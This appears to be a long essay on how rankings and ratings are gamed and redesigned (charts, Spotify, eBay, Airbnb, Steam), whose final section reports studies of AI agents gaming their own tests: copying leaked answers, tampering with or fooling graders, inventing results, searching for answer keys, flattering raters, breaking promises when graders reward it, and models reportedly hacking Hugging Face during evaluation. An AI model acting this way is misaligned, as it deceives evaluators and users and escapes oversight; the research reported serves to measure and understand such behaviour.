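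Outsiders can check only what a ranking body publishes. Spotify's daily charts were enough for Davies. But none of Smith's songs needed to come near a chart, and individual listening histories are private, so no outside musician could have discovered that one account was playing 636 songs a day. A service could publish the total plays for each person or company that receives royalties without revealing anything about listeners. If services had done this, rivals and journalists could have asked why an unknown musician from North Carolina had more family-plan plays than Taylor Swift.

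## How measures were redesigned, and whether it worked

Detection removes bad events after somebody has decided that they are bad. Redesign changes which events count, or what a high count earns, so it can discourage manipulation even when nobody can tell a fake play from a real one. The condition for profitable faking shows where a ranking body can intervene. With a delay before payment added, faking pays when

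(1 − d)G > cN + pF

Here d is the chance that checks remove the fakes before the reward arrives. As before, G is the gain, c the cost of each fake event, N the number needed, p the chance of punishment and F the penalty.

### What each lever does to the sum

Counting an event that is harder to fake raises c, the cost of faking. Billboard did this when it replaced shops' lists with till scans, and some sites do it by accepting reviews only from customers. But raising the cost may not be enough when fakes are very cheap. The record label that could gain $10,000 from 20,000 fake plays costing $100 would still have good reason to buy them at $1,000, unless it feared a penalty.

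Manipulation also costs more when people with a stake in the result can't report it themselves, as with ARIA's restrictions on sales reports from artists' own websites. A label that can't report its own sales has to bribe a shop or stage real transactions.

A cap on the plays counted per account makes the manipulator spread fake plays over more accounts. If a chart counted at most ten plays of a song per account, the label would need 2,000 accounts. Verifying them at $0.26 each would add $520 to its costs. A cap of one play would add $5,200, but it would also exclude nearly all of a devoted fan's plays.

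Delaying the reward can do much more. If checks remove the fakes before payment nine times out of ten, the $10,000 prize is worth only $1,000 to the label on average. But delay still depends on detection, and it makes honest musicians wait for their money too. The remaining option is to give the measure less weight, which reduces G and also gives people less reason to distort the measure.

### Why less weight can mean more accuracy

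The economists Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, worked out how far a designer should go. One of their examples is a search engine that ranks websites using text the sites' owners can adjust. Each site has a real quality, q, and a gaming ability, g, which covers its owner's skill at search engine optimisation and willingness to do it. The engine sees only the measure

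x = q + bg

where b is the weight it puts on the measure. The more the measure counts, the more the owners push it up. The engine then estimates each site's quality as b times x. If quality and gaming ability are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the mean squared error of the estimate is

(1 − b)² + b⁴

The first term is the error from responding too little to real differences in quality. The second is the error from gaming, which depends on b in two ways, because b affects both how the owners behave and how the engine uses the result.

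| Weight, b | Share of the measure's variation due to quality | Mean squared error |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 (ignore the measure) | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.59 (best weight if the engine commits in advance) | 74% | 0.29 |
| 0.68 (where repeated updating settles) | 68% | 0.32 |
| 1 (assume that nobody will game it) | 50% | 1.00 |

An engine that studied websites before anyone gamed them would choose a weight of 1, and once owners responded, it would do no better than if it had ignored the measure. It would then collect new data and recalculate. The best weight for data that owners produced under weight b is 1/(1 + b²), so the first update cuts the weight to 0.5. Owners then game less, the data improve, and the next update raises the weight to 0.8. The swings shrink until the weight settles at about 0.68, which is the best weight for the data that owners produce under it.

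Frankel and Kartik show that the engine can reduce its error by committing to a lower weight. Cutting the weight from 0.68 to 0.59 discourages some gaming, which lowers the unavoidable part of the error from 0.32 to 0.26. Underusing the data adds back 0.03, for a total of 0.29. A small cut is worthwhile because moving slightly away from the best weight for the data adds almost no error, and the reduction in gaming removes more than that.

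The commitment is hard to keep. An analyst with data produced under a weight of 0.59 would correctly report that 0.74 fits them better. If the engine switched, its error would fall to 0.26 until the owners noticed, then rise to 0.37. Competition adds to the difficulty, because a bank that deliberately underused credit scores would lose out to rivals. A platform with its own ranking has more freedom.

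The improvement in this example is only about 9%, and the result depends on what the designer wants to estimate. If every owner gamed equally, the ranking would lose no information. If gaming ability is itself valuable, as the ability to study for an exam may be, the designer may want to give the measure more weight. In this example, that happens once gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the designer wants to estimate. The gain from commitment can be much larger when worse sellers game more, which Frankel and Kartik consider plausible for fake reviews.

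Their model is deliberately simple and can't be used to calculate how many streams Billboard should count as an album, but it suggests putting less weight on the signals that are easiest to manipulate. For a credit score, that might mean relying more on the length of a borrower's credit history and less on how much of their credit they are using.

Ratings on Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, also suggest that a measure can be more informative when less depends on it. *Tit for Tat?* (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020) describes how public ratings rose from 2005 onwards, and by 2014, 80.7% were between 4.75 and 5 stars. Clients knew that a low rating could mean less work for a freelancer and felt bad about giving one. Private feedback, which did less damage to freelancers' prospects, did not show the same steady rise. Clients inflated the public ratings out of kindness rather than to game the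 measure, so this case isn't a direct test of the model. If a platform began ranking freelancers by their private feedback and clients found out, the private ratings might rise too.

### Making new raters earn their influence

A ranking body can also give some people more weight than others. In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, the computer scientists Resnick and Sami adapt an idea from prediction markets, which reward people who improve a shared forecast and punish those who make it worse. Under their influence limiter, a new account's rating of a film barely changes what the system predicts other people will think of it. The account gains influence if its ratings turn out to be helpful and loses influence if they mislead.

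A simplified version shows the burden on honest newcomers. Suppose a site wants 1,000 fake accounts to start with no more combined influence than one trusted rater. Each new account must then start with a thousandth of full influence. If every helpful rating doubles an account's influence, an honest newcomer needs ten helpful ratings to reach full influence. Protecting against a million fake accounts would raise that number to 20. An attacker can build up influence in the same way, but only by first supplying useful ratings.

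Resnick and Sami proved that no design can avoid this loss of information entirely. According to IGERT, an American graduate research programme, they showed that any recommender able to withstand n fake raters must, in the worst case, discard about log n of information from each genuine one. The loss is fairly modest because it grows logarithmically. In the example, protecting against a thousand times as many fake raters only doubles the wait. But many people review a hotel or two and never return, so a site that used this method would learn little from them.

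The method also needs later evidence of whether a rating was right. A film site can get this by asking the person who watched the film, but a music chart has nothing similar, because the number of plays is what the chart reports.

### eBay stops sellers from retaliating

Until May 2008, buyers and sellers on eBay could each rate the other after a sale, so a seller could wait for the buyer's rating and retaliate if it was bad. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan (2018), in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, found that when a buyer rated first and left a negative or neutral rating, the seller left a bad rating in return 37% of the time. When the buyer's rating was positive, the seller left a bad one only 0.04% of the time. Sellers who rated first gave bad ratings to only 1.17% of buyers, so sales that disappointed both sides can't explain the pattern.

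The threat of retaliatory ratings from sellers kept some buyers quiet and made poor sellers look better than they were. In 2007 eBay added anonymous star ratings for things like shipping speed, which sellers could see only as averages, but retaliation continued. From May 2008 eBay allowed sellers to leave buyers only a positive rating or none.

*Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard* (Klein, Lambertz and Stahl, 2016) reports that once buyers could complain safely, they at first complained more about sales made before the change. But Hui and colleagues examined eBay's electronics sales from July 2007 to July 2009 and found that negative ratings fell by 50%, low star ratings by 19% and disputes by 17%. The fall in disputes is especially good evidence that service improved, because a buyer who wants a refund has a reason to open a dispute whatever the rating rules are.

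Klein and colleagues followed about 15,000 eBay users and found that sellers' average star rating rose by 0.058 from 4.71. The rise was small on a five-star scale but closed a fifth of the gap to a perfect score. Sellers with below-median ratings improved by 0.09 and the rest by 0.03. Part of that difference may be due to luck, since sellers who had an unusually bad year tend to do better in the next, but luck would not raise both groups.

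The two teams disagree about why buyers became happier. Klein and colleagues found no increase in the rate at which sellers left eBay and concluded that sellers had improved their service. Hui and colleagues attributed 49% to 77% of the improvement to bad sellers leaving or selling less.

Hui and colleagues separate changes in who sells from changes in how well they sell. For example, a bad seller gets ten complaints on 100 sales, and a good seller gets two on 100. After a reform, the bad seller gets four complaints on 50 sales and the good one gets three on 150, so total complaints fall from 12 to seven. If neither had changed its service, the shift in sales would have cut complaints to eight, so the shift accounts for four-fifths of the improvement and better service for one-fifth. Calculating the effect of service first instead attributes three-fifths to the shift and two-fifths to service,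 so such percentages are approximate.

Hui and colleagues argue that Klein and colleagues missed the departures because they had been tracking the same sellers for a year before the change, and established sellers are less likely to leave. They add that a failing professional may keep an account to sell an old phone, so counting closed accounts understates the effect. When they applied their method to Klein and colleagues' data, they still attributed 48% to 58% of the improvement to bad sellers selling less or leaving. Their interpretation seems better, but both studies compare eBay before and after May 2008, and Hui and colleagues concede they can't rule out other changes in the company or the economy.

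The reform took away a way for honest sellers to warn one another about buyers who cause trouble, and large sellers contested it. It also gave buyers more power to demand a refund by threatening a bad rating. eBay's *Updates to Feedback* lists extortion as one of the reasons the company will remove a bad rating.

### What a silent buyer means

Even after the reform, many unhappy buyers said nothing. In *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (2015), the economists Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis proposed treating that silence as information by dividing a seller's positive ratings by all the seller's transactions instead of by the number of ratings. In an experiment on eBay, they ranked sellers who scored well on this measure higher in some buyers' search results, and those buyers were more likely to return to the site.

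In a made-up case, two sellers each complete 100 orders. The better one receives 40 positive ratings and one negative, and the worse one receives 25 positive and one negative.

| Way of counting | Better seller | Worse seller |
|---|---:|---:|
| Positive share of ratings | 98% | 96% |
| Positive share of all orders | 40% | 25% |
| Positive share if every silent order counts as positive | 99% | 99% |

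Counting silence separates the two sellers much more clearly, but it would hurt an honest seller whose customers are too busy to leave ratings. Sellers in the experiment also couldn't see the measure. If eBay published it, sellers would have a reason to pester buyers for ratings, and silence would become less informative.

eBay has since moved in the opposite direction. It began adding automatic positive ratings for British sellers at the end of April 2025. An order qualifies if it arrives on time with tracking, and the buyer reports no problem and leaves no rating within seven days of delivery. The automatic rating raises the seller's percentage and disappears if the buyer later reports a problem, while a rating from the buyer replaces it. American sellers got the feature in September 2025, according to cllct's *eBay aims to boost seller trust with Automated Feedback feature*, which quotes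 eBay as saying that only about one buyer in three leaves feedback. eBay's *Get recognised for great service* announced it for Australia, starting in March.

Most silent buyers are probably satisfied, and a tracked delivery is harder for a seller to fake than a friendly comment. But if Nosko and Tadelis are right that buyers who leave no feedback are often disappointed, the new percentage will make good and bad sellers look more alike, as the last row of the table shows. An honest seller who ships cheap items without tracking gets no automatic ratings. There seems to be no published test of whether the feature helps buyers choose.

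### Airbnb hides reviews until both sides have written

Airbnb had a similar problem with retaliation but continued to let hosts and guests review each other. Before 2014, it published each review as soon as it was submitted, so a host could read a guest's review before writing about the guest. Mantica's *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews* describes an experiment in which Airbnb hid some pairs of reviews until both people had submitted theirs or two weeks had passed since checkout. Airbnb later adopted the rule for everyone.

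The new rule raised the share of guests who included negative text by 12% and the share of hosts who did so by 17%. People also reviewed more often, apparently out of curiosity about what the other person had written, and the second review arrived 35% sooner. But guests' average rating fell by only 0.25%, or about a hundredth of a star.

The average moved so little partly because hiding reviews removed two distortions that had offset each other. Guests no longer had to flatter a host to get a kind review in return, but they also could not retaliate against a critical review. Holtz and Fradkin report that one-star ratings from guests fell by 31%, even though ratings fell slightly overall.

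More candid reviews did not produce a measurably better market. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2018), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, found no reduction in adverse selection, which would have meant worse hosts losing business to better ones. A likely reason is that guests can hardly notice a difference of a hundredth of a star in ratings. The experiment did little harm to honest hosts, though a new host might have to wait two weeks for a first review to appear.

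A second Airbnb experiment gives a stronger warning against judging a reform by the reviews it produces, because ratings can fall without becoming more accurate. The company offered a $25 coupon to some guests who had not yet reviewed a property that had no reviews. The offer raised the review rate by 70% and cut the share of five-star ratings by eight percentage points, so the reviews looked more complete and more honest. But Fradkin's *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* reports that the coupons did not increase the nights booked at these properties over the following year, and that the match between guests and properties got slightly worse. His explanation is that guests who reviewed for the coupon gave ratings that tracked quality less closely.

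eBay's reform appears to have achieved far more than Airbnb's. Sellers on eBay had been retaliating openly against more than a third of critical buyers, so there was more to fix, and every seller knew that the rule had changed and could respond. But the research designs also differ. Airbnb assigned its rule at random, whereas the eBay studies would credit the reform with anything else that improved service in the same months. Some of the gap between the two results may come from that.

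### Steam counts only its own customers

Steam, Valve's online store for computer games, lets developers create keys that unlock a game without a purchase on Steam. Developers sell these keys through other stores and give them to Kickstarter backers and journalists. They can also give keys to friends in return for positive reviews, at almost no cost.

In September 2016 Valve stopped counting reviews from people who had used such keys toward a game's score, though the reviews stayed on the page. Valve said it had found at least 160 games whose key users were substantially more positive than its own customers, and that the change would move about 14% of games into a different category, such as from "Positive" to "Mixed". Many of those games had been close to the boundary between two categories, so the 14% is not an estimate of the share of developers who had cheated.

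Users who activate a game with a key may also be more positive without trying to manipulate the score. Someone who paid for a game on Kickstarter two years before its release is likely to be a fan. Excluding fans may bring the score closer to a typical customer's opinion, but small developers who had built their audience elsewhere lost many honest reviews from their scores. A game with 30 reviews from backers and five from Steam customers would have only five that counted.

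The rule made fake reviews more expensive but not impossible. A developer can still pay people to buy the game on Steam and reimburse them privately, as the Amazon sellers did. If Steam keeps 30% of the price, each fake review of a $10 game costs the developer $3 plus whatever the reviewer charges. Valve's figures show how many scores changed, but nobody seems to have measured whether the new scores predict players' satisfaction better than the old ones.

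### Spotify changes what a play earns

Spotify didn't change how it counts plays, but it changed how it pays for them. Since early 2024 it has paid recording royalties only on tracks with at least 1,000 plays in the previous 12 months. It said that tracks below the threshold had earned an average of three cents a month, and that much of this money never reached musicians because distributors set minimum withdrawals. The money now goes to the owners of more popular tracks. Spotify also began charging labels and distributors for tracks with blatantly artificial plays. Distributors have said the charge is about €10 for each track with at least 90% fake plays.

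Spotify's threshold of 1,000 plays a year makes it harder to spread fake plays across many songs, which was Michael Smith's main protection. His 2017 plan amounted to about 241 million plays a year. If he had divided them equally among four services and 100,000 songs, each song would have had about 600 plays on Spotify and earned nothing there. But he could have passed the threshold by using 60,000 songs. Each would have had fewer than three plays a day on Spotify, so his songs would still have looked obscure.

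The charge should deter schemes like Smith's more effectively, because it grows with the number of songs. At 0.3 cents a play, a million fake plays earn $3,000. Putting them all on one song risks a charge of €10, while spreading them over 1,000 songs risks €10,000. Together, the two rules push fake plays towards fewer songs, where a simple check of each song's total is more likely to find them. Spotify still has to detect the fake plays before it can charge, and a song on which half the plays are genuine would fall below a 90% cutoff.

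The threshold costs most honest musicians little. A song with 900 plays a year loses about $2.70, though a musician with 50 such songs loses $135. The charge could be more harmful. If a song has 100 real plays, a stranger could buy 1,000 fake ones for about $1 to $5, at the prices journalists paid, and make more than 90% of its plays artificial. The distributor would then owe about €10 and might pass the bill to a musician who had done nothing wrong.

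Spotify does not seem to have published figures on artificial plays before and after the change. The rules also do not deter bettors, and Malcolm Todd's label or distributor would have had to pay any €10 charge for the fake plays of "Earrings".

### The redesigns compared

The table includes the chart, app store and leaderboard reforms from earlier sections. Where nobody has documented a new form of manipulation, the last column gives the most likely one.

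| Redesign | What changed | What improved | Where manipulation moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billboard, 1991 | Till scans replaced shops' ranked lists | Country and rap sales became visible, as did implausible reports | False scans, discounted singles and bundles |
| Billboard, 2011–2020 | Minimum album price, then no credit for albums included with tickets or merchandise | Sales came closer to a deliberate choice of the album | Boxed sets and multiple editions |
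| Google Play's top charts | Use of an app counts as well as installs | Cheap install campaigns had no clear effect on chart entry | Payments for reaching levels and buying items |
| Expedia's purchase requirement | Only customers can review | Anonymous fakes and attacks on rivals became more expensive | Probably bookings of a hotel's own empty rooms |
| eBay, 2008 | Sellers can no longer rate buyers negatively | Disputes fell by 17% and negative ratings by 50% | Buyers' threats of bad ratings |
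| Nosko and Tadelis's measure | Silence counts against a seller in search results | Buyers were more likely to return | Probably requests for ratings, if sellers learned of it |
| Airbnb, 2014 | Reviews stay hidden until both sides write or two weeks pass | Reviews became more candid, with no detectable effect on the market | None documented |
| Steam, 2016 | Reviews from outside keys no longer affect the score | About 14% of games changed category; accuracy unmeasured | Probably refunded purchases on Steam |
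| Spotify, 2024 | No royalties below 1,000 plays a year, and charges for fake plays | No published figures on fake plays | Probably fewer songs with more plays each |
| eBay, 2025 | Silence after a tracked, on-time delivery counts as positive | No published test | None documented |
| Arena, 2025–2026 | Preliminary labels for privately tested models, which must match the released version | Developers can no longer keep a rank earned by a different model | Private testing of several variants continues |

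## AI agents that reach their own tests, graders and raters

Most of these redesigns assumed that people gaming a ranking could not edit the count itself, but an AI agent often works on the same computer as its test. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often agents exploit this access when they could also do the task honestly.

### Thirteen models and their shortcuts

Thaman, an independent researcher, gave 13 models from four companies multi-step jobs such as cleaning data, searching server logs, speeding up a program and rebuilding damaged files. As in many public tests of agents, the working folders contained grading scripts and related files that the agent could read. The instructions did not mention cheating or monitoring. A grader outside the agent's reach checked the answers, and a separate program searched the activity logs for shortcuts, so an agent could be flagged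 for taking a shortcut even if its answer was correct.

In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight commands if done honestly. Instead it found a file in the folder that contained the answers and copied them, using two commands. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small prediction model. It read the checking script, saw that it never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty file and invented accuracy figures.

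Thaman sorted the shortcuts into six kinds, most of which have a rough human counterpart.

| Shortcut | What the agent does | Human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | Copies results from files near the task | A pupil who finds the answer key |
| Tampering | Edits the scoring code or settings | A chart compiler's employee who alters the totals |
| Skipped steps | Invents intermediate results | The shop in Raleigh that scanned unsold records |
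| Gaming the checker | Satisfies the form of a check without the substance | People paid to install an app they never open |
| Special-casing | Fits its answer to the visible tests | The Texarkana contractors who taught the test items |
| Blocking the grader | Crashes or stalls the scoring program | eBay sellers whose threats kept buyers quiet |

Skipped steps made up 31% of the shortcuts and leaked answers 24%. The rates varied widely between models.

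| Model | Tasks solved | Shortcuts, standard tasks | Shortcuts, harder tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
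| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved about the same share of tasks, so greater ability alone does not explain the shortcuts. Small differences in the table mean little. Some of the lowest rates are also hard to reconcile with the sample size. Each model had fewer than 100 scored attempts in each type of task, so a single shortcut would be more than 1%, yet Thaman reports 0.4% to 0.8% for DeepSeek-V3 in every type. These may be weighted averages, and the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to depend on their exact values.

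The best evidence on reinforcement learning comes from two DeepSeek models with the same base model. DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, and R1-Zero took shortcuts over 20 times as often. But the two differ in everything DeepSeek did after building the base model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The Claude 4.5 models took no shortcuts on the standard tasks, though Anthropic also used some reinforcement learning to train them. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested the effect of reinforcement learning more directly by training models in four games with built-in loopholes. The models often learned to exploit them without being told to.

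All 13 models took more shortcuts on harder versions of the tasks, although the increases for the two Claude 4.5 models were too small to be individually significant. The harder versions had the same shortcuts available, but a typical honest solution took 23 commands instead of 12. A record label considering fake plays compares their cost with the prize. An agent can also be choosing between a shortcut and honest work, so the same shortcut saves more work when the honest solution is longer.

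Shortcuts were also more common when Thaman linked several steps into a chain. Longer chains give an agent more chances to take a shortcut, which explains part of the increase. If an agent had a 2% chance of taking a shortcut at each step, it would take at least one in about 4% of two-step chains and 10% of five-step chains. But this would make the rate rise steadily, and it actually jumped at chains of five steps. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the agent cannot see. Thaman attributes the jump to agents turning to shortcuts when they cannot check their own work.

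### How able is GPT-5.6 Sol?

Cheating can make a score useless even when the evaluator catches it. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it cheated at a higher detected rate than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

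METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
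| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting every cheat as a failure, which is METR's usual method, may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting cheats as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three resulting estimates robust. ARIA can discard a suspicious shop's sales because other shops still report theirs, but another model's results cannot replace the ones METR discards.

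METR still judged that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. Its independent evaluation therefore relied partly on the developer's own figures. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, though METR said it had not changed any conclusions as a result.

METR found it reassuring that the model cheated fairly openly and that OpenAI detected and shared incidents of misbehaviour, which suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. By this reasoning, a later model that is caught cheating less often is not necessarily an improvement, since it might only have learned to hide its cheating.

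### Answers stored elsewhere

Rogero collected several cases from 2026 in which agents looked for answers beyond their own test folder. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which test it was taking and searched the internet for the answer key, succeeding twice and failing 16 times. In June, the coding company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a software repair test. The reviewer judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had found a known solution rather than working one out. A score obtained this way measures how well the model searches rather than how well it repairs software, although a programmer at work would be right to look for an existing fix.

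In the most serious case, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and test data. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (quoted in Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and promised to support a joint investigation.

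The models were apparently trying to cheat on their tests, according to Rogero's review, which cites OpenAI's statement and an independent investigation that METR published in August. The models also attacked several other organisations. A label that fakes sales mainly harms rival musicians and people who rely on the chart, but these victims were not competing for a score.

In early July, OpenAI discovered that its models had been misusing one of its internal systems for more than two months. It withdrew their access and fixed the flaws but continued training, and the attacks on Hugging Face followed soon afterwards. Rogero argues that by training models while they were successfully hacking, OpenAI was reinforcing the behaviour. That is true if the hacking raised the scores used in training, which seems likely for at least some of it. Rogero's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,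 campaigns to stop people developing more powerful AI, so it has an interest in how the episode is interpreted.

### Pleasing human raters

An AI can influence a human grader through its answers, or without using language at all. In an early experiment that Rogero describes, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to hover in front of it, which looked like a grasp to the person watching.

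In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (November 2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small language models on ratings from simulated users. Some models learned to claim that a failed booking had succeeded, and others encouraged a simulated former addict to take drugs, because these users rated such answers highly. When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to recognise them and behaved normally with everyone else.

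A check on average satisfaction would miss this, because if 20 users in 1,000 receive harmful advice and like it, the average rises slightly. Williams and colleagues also found that standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the behaviour. But they used another language model to simulate the users, and real people may respond to manipulation differently.

A public case followed within six months, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in late April 2025. It began withdrawing the update a few days later because the updated model flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this and other changes had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

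OpenAI's usual tests had looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were probably genuine, unlike a bought review, but a user can like an answer at the time without being better off for it.

Later research suggests that sycophancy was not confined to one update. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than other people did. Participants rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the models more, so a developer that trains on such ratings has to correct for their bias toward flattery.

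Replacing the human rater with a model can introduce other errors. In April 2026 OpenAI traced ChatGPT's unusually frequent mentions of goblins to a rating model it had built to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. The rating model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned mischievous creatures. OpenAI then used some of those answers to train later models, which spread the habit. This could happen even if ChatGPT had no aim of pleasing a rater.

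### Separating the grader from the user

An agent that takes a shortcut may be following a habit that training rewarded, or it may be trying to work out what the grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second behaviour reward-seeking. It is normally hard to detect, because a model that aims to satisfy the grader and one that aims to help the user act alike whenever the grader rewards helpful work.

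The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore taught models that the two wanted different things. Python programmers can build a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension, and the choice is mostly a matter of taste. Højmark and colleagues trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which graders preferred comprehensions and users preferred loops. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed the preferences. They then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated

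grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when the user prefers them

If the first copy wrote comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap would be negative for a model that followed users and near zero for one that ignored both the grader and users. Teaching a model only about the grader would not have worked, because it might reasonably infer that users wanted the same thing.

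Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. They used three such coding habits, and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, while their preferences among the other three changed much less. Later versions are therefore unlikely to have simply become better at absorbing documents, since that should have strengthened those preferences too. The trend was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks but mixed in the other two.

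Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
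| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it predicted the grader would reward, so a developer that saw only the 9% result might wrongly conclude that this version was more honest than the early one. A second test, in which the model could complete its task only by falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

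To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one copy of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each copy had learned to please, but the copy trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that copy and to a bias in the original model. A single positive gap is therefore weaker evidence than a gap that grows during training.

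The results also differ between models. On the choice between loops and comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and two points for Kimi K2.5, another open model. Versions that Redwood Research had trained to cheat had gaps of 86 and 15 points respectively. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, posted by the blogger vigji on 4 December 2026, reported that the effect did not replicate in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This was a project for a training course, and Olmo's training may have differed from o3's in important ways, but the result is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seeking.

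Models sometimes write about the grader without any such preparation. A user asked a late version of o3 for an odd number, but a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. Højmark and colleagues chose that example for its clarity, but on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned about graders in about 30% of transcripts. Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the instructions nor the model's writing mentioned grading. A model could recognise that it was taking a test and still do the work honestly, so awareness of a grader doesn't by itself show that the model is aiming at the score.

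### Why varied training may favour seeking reward

Training can make a trait more common without rewarding the trait itself. Suppose half of a model's answers open with a compliment, and those answers score 0.6 on average while the others score 0.4. If training makes each kind of answer more frequent in proportion to its score, the share with compliments rises from 50% to 60%, even if they scored well for some other reason. The Price equation, which biologists use to study natural selection, gives the general rule for this simple kind of selection:

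change in the trait's average = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows the effect in a small simulation where reward depended only on the quality of an action. A second trait that earned no reward became more common when it tended to accompany good actions and rarer when it tended to accompany poor ones, but it could not spread if it never appeared.

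Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait spread during training. The paper predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

Suppose each round of training makes any strategy that succeeds twice as common. Suppose also that in every environment, a trick that works only there starts out 1,000 times as common as the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. After 20 rounds in one environment, both have doubled 20 times, so the trick is still 1,000 times as common. If the 20 rounds take place in 20 different environments, each trick doubles only once, while the general strategy doubles 20 times and becomes about 500 times as common as any one trick.

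*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed toy model. In that model, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it starts out very rare, as long as there is enough variety, and the rarer it is at the start, the more variety it needs. The post presents this as a hypothesis about real models.

Doing what the user intended is also a general strategy, so variety should help it too. Suppose it also starts 1,000 times as common as reward-seeking. If graders reward the intended behaviour in 19 of the 20 environments, it doubles 19 times and stays about 500 times as common. If they reward it in only ten, reward-seeking catches up. In this example, variety makes both strategies more common than the local tricks, but reward-seeking gains on the intended behaviour only where the graders are wrong.

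### Shortcuts as ordinary problem solving

Many of the recorded shortcuts have a less worrying explanation. Thaman instructed the agents to complete a task with the tools provided but did not specify which files were off limits. An employee who found a ready-made index beside a huge log might use it and think this was helpful. When models whose reasoning Thaman could read took shortcuts, they gave an explicit reason 72% of the time, often that the shortcut was more efficient. On this view, o3 solved a loosely worded problem well, and the mistake was in the test setup, which left the answers in the folder.

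Faulty tests can also make honest errors look like cheating. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes training models with a checker that had a loophole and measuring how much better they scored on it than on a secure one. This gap grew about five times more slowly than the models' reward, and training never produced a high rate of hacking. Many of the apparent hacks were honest attempts with bugs that the weaker checker missed.

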